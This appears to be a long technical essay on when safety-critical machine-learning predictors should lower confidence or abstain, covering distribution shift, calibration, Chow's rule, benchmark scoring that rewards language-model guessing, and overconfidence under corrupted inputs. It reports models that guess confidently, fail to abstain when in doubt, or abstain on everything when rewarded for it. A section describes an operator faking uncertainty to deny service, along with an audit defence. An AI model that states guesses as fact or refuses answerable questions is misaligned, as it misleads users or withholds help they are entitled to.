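# Why predictors in safety-critical use should be cautious or abstain when uncertain

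## The argument for caution and the ideas it uses

Machine-learning models learn from examples and work best on inputs that resemble those examples. Inputs in medicine and driving often differ from the training examples, and a wrong output can injure someone. A conservative predictor is a model that lowers its confidence, gives no answer or assumes the worse outcome where it has little training data. The argument that safety-critical systems should work this way has six premises, and its strength in a given setting depends on which of them hold there.

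A tumour detector can be less accurate at hospitals it wasn't trained on. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to classify small square patches of lymph-node tissue as tumour or normal, using roughly 302,000 patches from 30 slides at three hospitals. The network correctly classified 93.2% of other patches from those same slides, 84.9% of patches from a fourth hospital and 70.3% of patches from a fifth. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The fourth hospital's figure is probably slightly too high, since the team used that hospital's data to decide when to stop training. The team deliberately chose the fifth hospital as a hard case because its patches looked the most different.

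The drop at the fifth hospital is more likely due to how hospitals prepare slides than to harder tissue. Harder tissue cannot explain the whole drop, because when the team moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Pathology departments process, stain and scan tissue differently, and according to *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), a model may use the resulting technical traces as shortcuts instead of the biology. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports such traces in all ten of the large pathology models it covers. The models' internal representations indicated the hospital of origin more reliably than the type of cancer.

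The detector is a predictor, a function from an input to an output. For each patch it assigns a probability to "tumour" and a probability to "normal", and its confidence is the larger of the two. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the rate of correct answers. For example, of the patches given a confidence of 0.9, nine in ten should be classified correctly. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and finding the gap between confidence and the rate of correct answers in each bin. The average of these gaps, weighted by bin size, is the expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect.

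In *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) used images from the same fifth hospital, but with better image features, taken from a model that had already processed about 40 million pathology images. A standard neural classifier using those features got 81.1% of the patches right, with a calibration error of 0.189. This matches its error rate of 18.9%, as one would expect if the classifier was nearly certain about almost every patch, including the ones it got wrong. It missed 37.7% of the tumour patches, and since half the patches contained tumour, those misses make up practically all of its errors.

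Abstention means declining to predict. The simplest rule sets a threshold and withholds any answer whose confidence falls below it. Raising the threshold reduces coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer, and is meant to reduce selective risk, the error rate on those inputs. A threshold such as 0.9 would catch few mistakes by a classifier that is nearly certain of everything. The fallback is what happens to the withheld cases. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives two examples: a self-driving car in dense fog slows down or stops, and a tumour that a model cannot classify goes to a radiologist.

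### Four ways the world can differ from the training data

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The tumour detector's inputs changed in a way called covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the relation between input x and correct answer y, P(y|x), stays the same. A pathologist would give the same tissue the same diagnosis whatever the stain. Koh and colleagues also kept every hospital's data half tumour and half normal, so a change in class proportions was not the cause.

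Class proportions change in practice, for instance with the season. Under this label shift, P(y) changes but each disease looks the same as before. The right response is mostly to recalculate the model's probabilities using the new proportions. Suppose a well-calibrated detector, trained on equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, gives a patch an 80% probability of tumour. That is evidence of 4 to 1 in favour of tumour. In a clinic where only 5% of patches contain tumour, the starting odds are 1 to 19, so the corrected odds are 4 to 19 and the probability is about 17%. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes methods that estimate the new proportions from unlabelled data and a table of the model's known error rates, without retraining, though these methods rely on assumptions of their own.

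A change in the link itself is worse. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls this concept shift and ranks it as the most severe kind. COVID-19 supplied an example, which *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes: models that forecast how full a hospital would be went wrong because admissions swung towards high-risk patients while people with milder illness stayed away. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, gives a sense of how much the kind of shift matters. Koyun tested eight pathology models with a measure called AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Moved between the five hospitals of the tumour task, the models averaged between 0.885 and 0.996. Moved to tasks where the positive label meant something else, they averaged roughly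 0.5. (The tissue and the collection site changed as well in those tasks, so the new meaning is not the only suspect.)

The fourth kind concerns systems that act. A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, and it depends on the dynamics of its environment, meaning which situation follows from which action. A driving policy trained on dry asphalt may brake as usual on an icy road that looks ordinary, leaving the car sliding.

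*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points out that these kinds of shift can occur together, when a single change alters both the inputs and their link to the answer, and that a remedy for only one of them is then not enough. The kind of shift also limits what caution can do. A model can in principle detect unfamiliar inputs, meaning those that the training data represent poorly. But after a pure concept shift, only the answers have changed and every input looks familiar, so a model that is cautious about unfamiliar inputs would be no more cautious than before.

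### A coin and an unseen disease

A prediction of 50% can reflect either noise in the world or missing data. Someone who has watched a coin land heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses has good reason to predict a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, and more tosses will not improve the forecast. Someone who has never seen the coin tossed, and considers every possible bias equally likely, will also predict 50%.

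The difference shows when both people see more tosses. Under that starting assumption, the probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If both now see three heads in a row, the newcomer's estimate rises from 50% to 80%, while the veteran's stays at 50.0%. Researchers call the veteran's uncertainty aleatoric and the newcomer's epistemic, and a single confidence figure does not distinguish the two.

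An unseen disease is an extreme case of missing data. If a classifier trained to tell pneumonia from healthy lungs is given a scan of a patient with tuberculosis, its probabilities must still sum to one over two wrong labels. It may output 50/50 or 99/1, and its training data support neither. In *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023) call such inputs unknown. They also apply the term to inputs from familiar classes that the model gets wrong because its training data included too few similar examples.

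With the coin, it is sensible to act on the odds, accepting a bet that pays well enough and refusing one that does not. Asking a colleague does not help, because the colleague cannot predict the toss either. With the scan, a laboratory test or a doctor who has seen tuberculosis can settle the question, so handing the case over is worth some delay. Some medical cases are more like the coin. If a patch is so blurred that no pathologist could read it, sending it to one takes up the pathologist's time and adds no information, whereas a new slide would help.

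### What counts as conservative

The mildest form of caution is to give an answer with lower confidence. With K possible answers, the least confident prediction a model can make is a probability of 1/K for each. Lowering the confidence protects people only if a person or another program reads the number and acts on it. Abstention goes further by withholding the answer, which is hard to overlook but requires a fallback.

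Pessimistic valuation applies to choices between actions. The model estimates a plausible range for the value of each option and ranks the options by the low end. Suppose treatment A has helped patients by an average of 5 points on some scale over a thousand cases, with a plausible range of 4.8 to 5.2, and treatment B by an average of 6 points over a handful of cases, with a range of 2 to 10. B has the higher average, but a pessimist chooses A because 4.8 is higher than 2. An optimist compares the high ends and chooses B. Pessimistic valuation still produces a decision, so it can be used where nobody is available to take over. Choi and colleagues reserve the word "conservative" for models that can refrain from predicting when they are likely to be wrong. The wider use, which includes pessimism, is convenient because all three responses are motivated by the same concern about limited data.

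None of this makes a model accurate, and a calibrated model can also be inaccurate. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Koyun found a similar case among the pathology models. On a breast-tissue task with seven classes and only 1% of the training labels, the model that was worst at telling the classes apart was the best calibrated after a standard correction. The classifier built on it, which Koyun says "commits to almost nothing", had put 92% of the test images into one class.

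A conservative model is often miscalibrated on purpose. For example, it may be right 80% of the time when its confidence is 60%, because its designers wanted it to be underconfident. Choi and colleagues use a training method that pushes confidence below the true probability of being right. They argue that this is an easier target than perfect calibration and suits a model that can abstain.

Robustness is a separate idea, and means that a model stays accurate when the inputs shift. The Bayesian classifier of Zheng and colleagues, which averages over many functions that fit the data instead of choosing one, reached 97.3% accuracy at the fifth hospital, using the same image features on which the neural classifier performed so poorly. It missed 3.1% of the tumours and had a calibration error of 0.021. It classified every patch, so these results did not depend on abstention. The neural result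 comes from a single training run, so the exact size of the gap between the classifiers is uncertain, but if the gap is anywhere near this large, a better model can sometimes remove most of the errors that caution is meant to contain.

### The six premises

The argument for conservative predictors can now be stated in full.

1. In use, a model meets unfamiliar inputs.
2. It errs more often on them than on familiar ones.
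3. Its confidence does not fall enough to show this.
4. A wrong answer costs much more than no answer.
5. In a sequence of decisions, an early error breeds others.
6. A safe fallback exists.

Therefore, on unfamiliar inputs, the model should lower its confidence, abstain or assume the worse outcome.

The argument for caution applies when a model may receive unfamiliar inputs (premise 1), because a test score is evidence of how well the model performs only on inputs like those in the test. A model that inspects one product on one conveyor belt under fixed lighting may never receive any other kind of input. In that case, extra caution would make it answer less often without preventing any errors.

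Unfamiliarity does no harm by itself, so the argument needs a separate claim that errors rise on unfamiliar inputs (premise 2). Koh and colleagues also examined real shifts that caused no appreciable loss of performance, such as changes of location in object recognition for driving, and left them out of their benchmark for that reason. Where errors do not rise, a model that abstains on unfamiliar inputs withholds correct answers.

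If errors rise but confidence falls to match, an ordinary confidence threshold is enough, and nobody needs special training methods or detectors for unfamiliar inputs. The case for building conservative predictors, rather than just acting on the confidence score, therefore depends on confidence being misleading (premise 3). Confidence can be misleading to different degrees, since it may fall as errors rise but still fall too little.

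The possibility of error is a reason to abstain when a wrong answer is worse than no answer (premise 4), and how much worse it is determines how confident a model must be before it answers. In a photo album, labelling a cat as a dog is about as bad as leaving the picture unlabelled, so the model may as well guess. The harm from not answering also has to be weighed, because a delayed diagnosis can harm a patient and a stationary car can block an ambulance.

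When decisions come in sequence (premise 5), an error can do more harm and can also lead to the unfamiliar inputs with which the argument begins. A car that steers slightly wrong ends up at an angle to the lane that rarely occurs in recordings of careful human drivers, and another error is more likely on this unfamiliar input. How fast this compounding error can grow with the horizon T, the number of successive decisions, is a mathematical question. If decisions do not affect one another, as when a laboratory reads slides from unrelated patients, one mistake does not lead to others. The argument is then weaker but still holds, because a single missed tumour can be harmful enough to justify caution.

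The benefit of abstaining depends on the fallback (premise 6). Stopping a car is fairly safe on a quiet street but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway. Referring a scan to a radiologist helps only if there is time to look at it and the radiologist does better than the model on the cases it hands over, which may be hard for people too. Without a safe fallback, abstention moves the error somewhere else. Pessimistic valuation can still be used in that situation. A car that cannot stop safely has to choose a speed and a lane, and it can choose them as if the dark shape ahead were a person.

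## When abstaining beats guessing, and what it does to accuracy

Whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer (premise 4) depends on what people use the answer for. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up passenger limit for a lift. Once someone has put a number on how bad each outcome is, a short calculation gives the confidence below which a model should abstain.

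### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer has no penalty, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and abstaining has a penalty of c. Let p be the probability that the most likely answer is right. If the model gives that answer, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected penalty is 1 − p. Abstaining is better whenever p is below 1 − c. This is Chow's rule, which Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

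If a referral is a tenth as bad as an error, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. If a referral is at least half as bad as an error, a model with two possible answers should never abstain, because the likelier one always has a probability of at least 50%. If abstaining did no harm, the model would answer only when it was certain. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) assigns no penalty to abstention when its system checks scientific claims, but avoids this result by looking for the lowest error rate at a given coverage.

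The rule changes when some errors are worse than others. As an invented example, suppose we assign a loss of 100 to missing a tumour, 5 to a false alarm and 2 to referring a patch of tissue to a radiologist. If the probability of a tumour is p, clearing the patch has an expected loss of 100p, and flagging it has an expected loss of 5(1 − p).

| Tumour probability | Clear | Refer | Flag | Cheapest |
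|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2 | 4.95 | Clear |
| 3% | 3 | 2 | 4.85 | Refer |
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 4.50 | Refer |
| 70% | 70 | 2 | 1.50 | Flag |

Clearing a patch has a lower expected loss than referring it when 100p is less than 2, so the model should clear when the tumour probability p is below 2%. Flagging has a lower expected loss than referring when 5(1 − p) is less than 2, so the model should flag when p is above 60%. Between 2% and 60% it should refer. A single confidence threshold cannot reproduce this rule, because the model should refer a patch at a tumour probability of 3%, when it is 97% confident that the tissue is normal, but flag one at 65%, when it is much less confident.

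Without a radiologist, the model would switch from clearing a patch to flagging it at a probability of 5/105, or about 4.8%, where both choices have an expected loss of about 4.8. If the loss from a referral were greater than that expected loss, referring a patch would never be worthwhile.

All of this assumes the probabilities are right. Suppose the model outputs a tumour probability of 1% for each of 1,000 patches, but 10% of them contain tumours. It clears them all and misses 100 tumours, at a cost of 10,000. Referring them all would have cost 2,000. The opposite mistake costs much less. If the model outputs 10% and the truth is 1%, it refers patches it could have cleared, which adds an average cost of 1 per patch. Because a needless referral costs at most 2 and a wrongly cleared patch can cost 100, it makes sense to build a model that is too cautious rather than too bold, as long as the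 cost of referrals stays low. That cost may rise if thousands of extra patches arrive and the radiologists fall behind.

### The risk–coverage curve

People often disagree about how harmful an error is compared with an abstention, or don't know when they build a model. They can still measure how quickly errors fall as the model answers fewer cases. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) defines g(x) as 1 if the model answers input x and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the average of g(x), which is the fraction of inputs the model answers. Selective risk is the average of loss × g(x), divided by coverage. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, selective risk is the error rate on the inputs the model answers.

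Each confidence threshold gives one coverage and one selective risk, and plotting these pairs for all thresholds gives the risk–coverage curve. If the model's errors are concentrated among its least confident answers, selective risk drops as coverage shrinks. If confidence is unrelated to errors, the curve is flat, and abstaining discards the same fraction of right answers as of wrong ones.

For example, suppose a model answers four questions and gets one wrong, so its accuracy is 75% whichever answer is wrong. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, selective risk is zero for the one, two and three most confident answers and 25% for all four, an average of about 6%. If the wrong answer has the highest confidence, the four figures are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, an average of about 52%. Researchers call this average the area under the risk–coverage curve, and lower is better.

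Selective risk is undefined at zero coverage because it becomes zero divided by zero. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) describes a detector that did not give a definite verdict on any of 43 snapshots of computer memory. The main cause was the detector's underlying score, which put nearly all the snapshots in the middle band. Even with every uncertainty check switched off, 41 of the 43 still went to human review, so loosening the abstention rule could not have helped much.

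The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the cases. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who always announces a 30% chance of rain is calibrated, but no threshold can separate the good forecasts from the bad ones. A model whose confidence is 52% whenever it is right and 51% whenever it is wrong has a perfect curve but poor calibration. Rabanser, analysing why real models fall short of the ideal curve, also points out that calibration alone cannot fix errors in the ranking. Chow's rule, though, compares confidence with a cost, so the confidence values themselves must be accurate. A clinic whose model ranks cases well but gives inaccurate confidence values can look for a suitable threshold on a sample of its own labelled cases, which works as long as new cases resemble the sample.

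Fisch and colleagues raise a different problem with abstaining on the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose a patient has a 30% risk of developing lung cancer within six years. A model that predicts "no cancer" will probably be right, and one that abstains fails to report a risk that might change the patient's care. The most useful output is the 30%. Fisch and colleagues therefore train a second model to withhold predictions whose stated probability is unreliable. This reduced a summary measure of calibration error by 18–25% across several tasks, compared with withholding the least confident predictions. In the earlier coin example, their system can report 50% for a coin with 10,000 recorded tosses and abstain on a coin with none.

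### A thousand cases

Suppose model A answers all 1,000 cases and makes 100 errors. Model B answers 800, makes 16 errors and refers the other 200. B's selective risk is 2%, compared with 10% for A. But the usual accuracy score counts a referral as a failure, so A gets 90% and B gets 78.4%.

If each error carries a loss of e and each referral a loss of r, A's total loss is 100e and B's is 16e + 200r. B's loss is lower when 84e is greater than 200r, that is, when an error is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a referral. That condition seems easy to meet in a hospital, but probably not in a photo album.

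If B is simply A with a threshold added, then the 200 referred cases contain 84 of A's errors and 116 of its correct answers. Someone now has to redo the 116 cases that A got right, which is the drawback of abstaining here. The error rate also varies among the referrals. If the 100 least confident cases contain 60 errors and the next 100 contain 24, then referring the second hundred is worthwhile only when an error is more than about 4.2 times as bad as a referral. Otherwise, B might do better to refer only the first 100.

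The calculation also assumes that the doctor who receives the referrals makes no mistakes. If the doctor gets 20 of the 200 wrong, B's system makes 36 errors in total, and the break-even point rises from 2.4 referrals to about 3.1.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers of language models mostly compare them by plain accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason the models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They prove that guessing scores higher on average than abstaining when a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so it beats abstaining whenever p is above zero, even if the question is a stranger's birthday. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.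 The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing a false statement.

Two OpenAI models show how misleading accuracy can be. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave both of them SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini was more accurate, but it made nearly four times as many errors. If each error subtracted even a tenth of a point, GPT-5-mini would score higher. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy was not due to less knowledge, since it got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2% when both were instructed never to abstain.

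Scoring is only part of the explanation, because language models acquire the habit earlier, when they are first trained to continue text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this training leads to errors even if the text contains none. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of those facts that appeared exactly once in training. If 20% of the birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Errors again concentrate where data are thin (premise 2). A finished model can still avoid these errors by declining to answer, though it would then no longer be calibrated in the paper's sense. Later training can teach it to decline, but scoring by accuracy works against that training.

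The remedy in the 2025 paper is to deduct points for errors and state the deduction in the question. For a threshold t, a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0 and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3 points, and a threshold of 90% needs 9. This is Chow's rule again, with t in place of 1 − c.

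In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple form of abstention on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers twice and withholds the answer if it judges the two inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this double-check lowered accuracy for all four models, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. With a 1-point penalty for errors, it raised Gemini's average score from 0.43 to 0.52 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the double-check helped at every penalty. But without the double-check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to decline every question.

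Those models date from 2025, but the problem continued in 2026. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that April, answered 57% of questions correctly on a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, the highest score any model had reached at that point. But when it didn't know the answer, it gave a confident wrong one nearly nine times out of ten, according to the technology site Live in the Future.

The mathematics shows that accuracy scores favour guessing. It is plausible that developers' models guess because of those scores, since companies advertise their results on such tests, but this is harder to prove. Human ratings are another possible cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that developers also train models on these ratings, and that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. New benchmark rules would leave that incentive in place. Kalai and colleagues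 also acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so someone else has to choose t.

### Getting language models to abstain

Some questions have no good answer however much a model knows. For example, "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" can't be answered without the dog's weight. Asking for the weight counts as abstaining in *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some of these questions lacked details, some had false premises, and some were about things nobody knows. The benchmark also included answerable questions to detect models that abstain too often.

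Abstention was close to perfect on one set of questions about things nobody knows, but some models almost never abstained on MediQ, a medical set where the facts about the patient are incomplete. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24% in the two models that Kirichenko and colleagues compared with their versions before that training. Often the written reasoning expressed doubt, but the model then filled in the missing fact and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models fail to decline problems they internally represent as unsolvable.

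These findings are about models from the time of GPT-4o and o1, so they are poor evidence about the leading models of late 2026. They also depend on another language model's judgments of what counted as abstaining, which matched human judgments 88% of the time. The more lasting lesson is that getting better at answering questions doesn't automatically make a model better at declining to answer.

A well-written instruction listing when to abstain raised abstention, which is useful, but a model can follow such an instruction without weighing any costs. Moon tested this in November 2026 on 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts that contained a rule of the kind Kalai and colleagues propose. With a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, abstention fell by 0.8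 percentage points when the threshold was raised from 50% to 90%, although it should have risen.

The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon gave them the probability that they were right and asked them to apply the rule, so not knowing that probability can't fully explain their failure. The four larger models in the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, so the failure may be partly due to model size.

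A separate program can apply the threshold instead. It takes the model's own rating of its answer, corrects the rating using labelled questions, and withholds the answer if the result is too low. Raising the threshold can never increase coverage with this method. But the correction may not work on new questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, at a threshold of 75%, this method scored worse than adding the "I abstain" line.

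Training can also improve the ranking itself, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) aims to do. The model states its confidence in each answer, and the training method sorts a batch of answers by that confidence. A right answer gets a reward and a wrong one gets a penalty of the same size, which is larger for higher-ranked answers. In a batch of four, the sizes are about 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, from lowest rank to highest. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore over eight times as large at the top as at the bottom. This matches the earlier example, where the average selective risk was 52% with the wrong answer at the top and 6% with it at the bottom.

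Luo and colleagues compared this with a method that rewards only correctness and one that also rewards calibration. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining several facts. Among the tenth of answers with the highest confidence, accuracy was 66.0% with their method, 53.5% with the calibration reward and 45.5% with the correctness reward. On questions that all three versions got right or all three got wrong, the version trained only for correctness stated an average confidence of 1.00 when right and 0.98 when wrong, while theirs stated 0.89 and 0.52. Their version ranked its answers better, but its confidence figures were less trustworthy, with a calibration error of 0.24 compared with 0.05 for the version trained for calibration.

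Luo and colleagues then tested the models on medical exam questions, which they had not trained them on. All three versions got between 57% and 59% right when they answered every question, and the target was 75%. The version trained only for correctness could not reach the target at any threshold. The version trained for calibration reached it on the questions used to choose the threshold, but on new questions it answered 1.4% and got 72.2% of those right. Luo and colleagues' own version answered 3.0% and got 78.9% of those right. That is about 38 questions out of 1,273, too few to be sure that its true accuracy is above 75%, and someone else would have to answer the other 1,200 or more. Luo and colleagues expect stronger models to answer more of the questions, which seems right, but a good method for abstaining cannot make a model that is weak at medicine useful for it.

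Training can also make models abstain too often. Moon cites 2026 work in which models that could earn a reward for abstaining ended up abstaining on everything. Such a model would get a perfect score on a measure that counts only correct abstentions. *TIAR* (2026), which presents another training method, therefore uses a measure that also falls when a model declines questions it should have answered.

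### Unequal coverage between groups

Abstention can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy for some groups of people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) found this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, a study of five image and text datasets. The gaps in accuracy between groups often widened as the models abstained more.

Suppose, for example, that a model makes 90 errors on 900 patients from a majority group and 40 errors on 100 patients from a minority group. A confidence threshold withholds 90 answers in the majority group, including 60 of the errors, so the error rate among the remaining 810 falls from 10% to 3.7%. In the minority group, the model relies on a misleading shortcut and makes many of its errors with high confidence. The threshold withholds 40 answers but only 10 of the errors, so 30 errors remain among 60 answers, and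 the error rate rises from 40% to 50%. The overall error rate still falls from 13% to 6.9%, so anyone who looks only at that figure will think the threshold worked.

Jones and colleagues also explain when to expect this. They give each answer a margin, which is positive if the answer is right, negative if it is wrong, and further from zero the more confident the model is. If a group's margins are spread symmetrically around a point below zero, most of its answers are wrong. For common shapes of the distribution, the most confident answers are then wrong even more often than the rest, so raising the threshold lowers accuracy. If the centre is above zero, raising the threshold raises accuracy.

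This suggests fixing the model before adding abstention. When Jones and colleagues trained models to have similar accuracy in every group when answering all cases, abstention improved accuracy for each group. Fisch and colleagues note in their review of the field that other researchers have built fairness constraints into the choice of which cases to withhold. Both approaches generally require knowing which groups matter and having enough data on them, and a hospital may have neither the knowledge nor the data for a rare condition.

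A model can be equally accurate for two groups but answer less often for one of them. In the example, it gives an answer for 90% of majority patients and 60% of minority patients. Whether that hurts the minority patients depends on the fallback. They may benefit if a referral means a prompt appointment with a better diagnostician, but not if it means three months on a waiting list.

### Faked uncertainty

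An operator can also use abstention to turn people away. Suppose a lender wants to avoid applicants from a certain district but cannot legally reject them for it. It could train its model to output 55% confidence for those applicants, while still ranking the correct decision first, and send everything below 90% to a "further review" that never ends. The model's accuracy would not change, so an accuracy test would not reveal the manipulation. Rabanser shows that this attack works and calls it Mirage.

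The defence relies on faked uncertainty being badly calibrated. An auditor runs the lender's model on a reference set of past applications. If the model is right 95% of the time where it outputs 55%, the 40-point gap reveals the faking. The lender could respond by showing the auditor a model without faked uncertainty and using another one on customers. Rabanser therefore adds a cryptographic proof, which lets the auditor check that customers' answers come from the audited model without seeing its inner workings. The reference set has to include applicants like the ones the lender is turning away, or the audit will miss the faked uncertainty.

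This defence is hard to reconcile with the case for caution, because a calibration audit would also flag the deliberately underconfident models of Choi and colleagues. An auditor would need to know beforehand how underconfident a model is supposed to be, and on which inputs. An auditor can check a policy such as "We lower confidence on scans from machines that are missing from our training data." A lender would find it harder to write down a similar policy for one district.

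## Why confidence misleads under shift, and training that lowers it

Experiments from 2026 show that errors can rise on unfamiliar inputs (premise 2) without a matching fall in confidence (premise 3), though one of these experiments is weaker evidence than its author suggests. Researchers have also tried to fix this by training models to be less confident, which works best when the researchers can guess what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

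### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and then converts the scores into probabilities. With two answers, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. A gap of d gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so a gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%.

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each training example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right label. The loss is 0.11 when p is 90% and 0.01 when p is 99%, so training keeps raising p even on examples the model already gets right. The loss has no term for inputs outside the training set, so the network's confidence on them is a side effect of its mathematical form.

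Many neural networks consist of weighted sums and a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. A straight line leading away from the training data eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the scores change at constant rates, so the gap between the top score and the others keeps growing and confidence approaches 100%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that this happens in almost every direction, under mild conditions on the network.

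Suppose a network uses a lump's diameter to classify it as malignant or benign, and the gap between its scores for "malignant" and "benign" grows by 1 for every millimetre above 10. A 12 mm lump is classified as malignant with 88% confidence. If a clerk types 120 by mistake, the gap is 110 and the confidence is almost 100%, even if the training data contained no lump near that size.

The theorem applies to inputs that can lie arbitrarily far from the training data. Pixels have a maximum brightness, which limits how far away a photograph can be, so only experiments can show how confident a network is on a cloudy or blurred picture.

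### Satellite images under cloud

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on satellite and aerial images. They took 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on the output of each, using clean images from four datasets. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. The classifiers' average accuracy fell in every case.

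| Corruption | Clean images | Grade 3 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

Errors therefore rose, as premise 2 requires, though by very different amounts, and confidence did not fall to match. The average calibration error was below 0.04 on clean images but ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 under the heaviest cloud, depending on the encoder. Almost every classifier was overconfident under that cloud.

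The team then tested abstention by withholding the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence. This raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to zero as the corruption worsened, and for a few classifiers abstaining slightly lowered accuracy.

Part of that decline would occur even if confidence ranked the answers perfectly. Withholding a tenth of the answers can raise an accuracy of 84% to at most 93.3%, but it can raise the 15% accuracy under the heaviest cloud to at most 16.7%.

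A better measure is the excess area under the risk–coverage curve, which is how far the average selective risk lies above that of a perfect ranking. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under grade 3 cloud and 0.201 under grade 5. A random ranking would have an excess of roughly 0.15 at 84% accuracy and 0.28 at 15%. So the confidence ranking was about a quarter of the way from perfect to random on clean images, and 70% of the way or more under heavy cloud. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that abstention cannot avoid confident errors. These figures suggest that confidence still carried a little information under heavy cloud, though probably too little to rely on.

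The usual corrections helped only partly. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by one number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a labelled sample. The team chose that number using clean images, as a user with no cloudy ones would have to. For the encoders trained on satellite and aerial imagery, the average calibration error under grade 3 cloud was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Averaging five separately trained classifiers reduced the error somewhat at grade 3 but increased it at grade 5 for one encoder.

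A Gaussian-process classifier, the same family of method that Zheng and colleagues used successfully on pathology images, roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud. On clean images it tripled the error, from about 0.036 to 0.108. For someone who works mostly with clean images, this caution would usually make calibration worse and rarely help.

Choosing the encoder with the best calibration on clean images would not have helped either. The team ranked the encoders by calibration on clean images and again under grade 3 cloud, and the rank correlation between the two was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

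Lehmann and colleagues tentatively attribute the overconfidence to the encoder. The classifier receives only the encoder's numbers, so if these change little when cloud covers the image, it has no basis for lowering its confidence. On a similarity scale where 1 means that corruption leaves the arrangement of the images unchanged, encoders trained on satellite and aerial imagery averaged about 0.82, and those trained on everyday photographs about 0.61. Errors made with over 90% confidence on images whose numbers had shifted more than usual accounted for about 14% of test images in the first group and 6% in the second.

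This is a correlation across 15 encoders that also differ in size and design. One encoder, Panopticon, changed little under corruption but was still the least overconfident by this count. The team used artificial clouds and did not retrain the encoders, so results could differ with real weather or a fully retrained model.

### Videos with fewer frames

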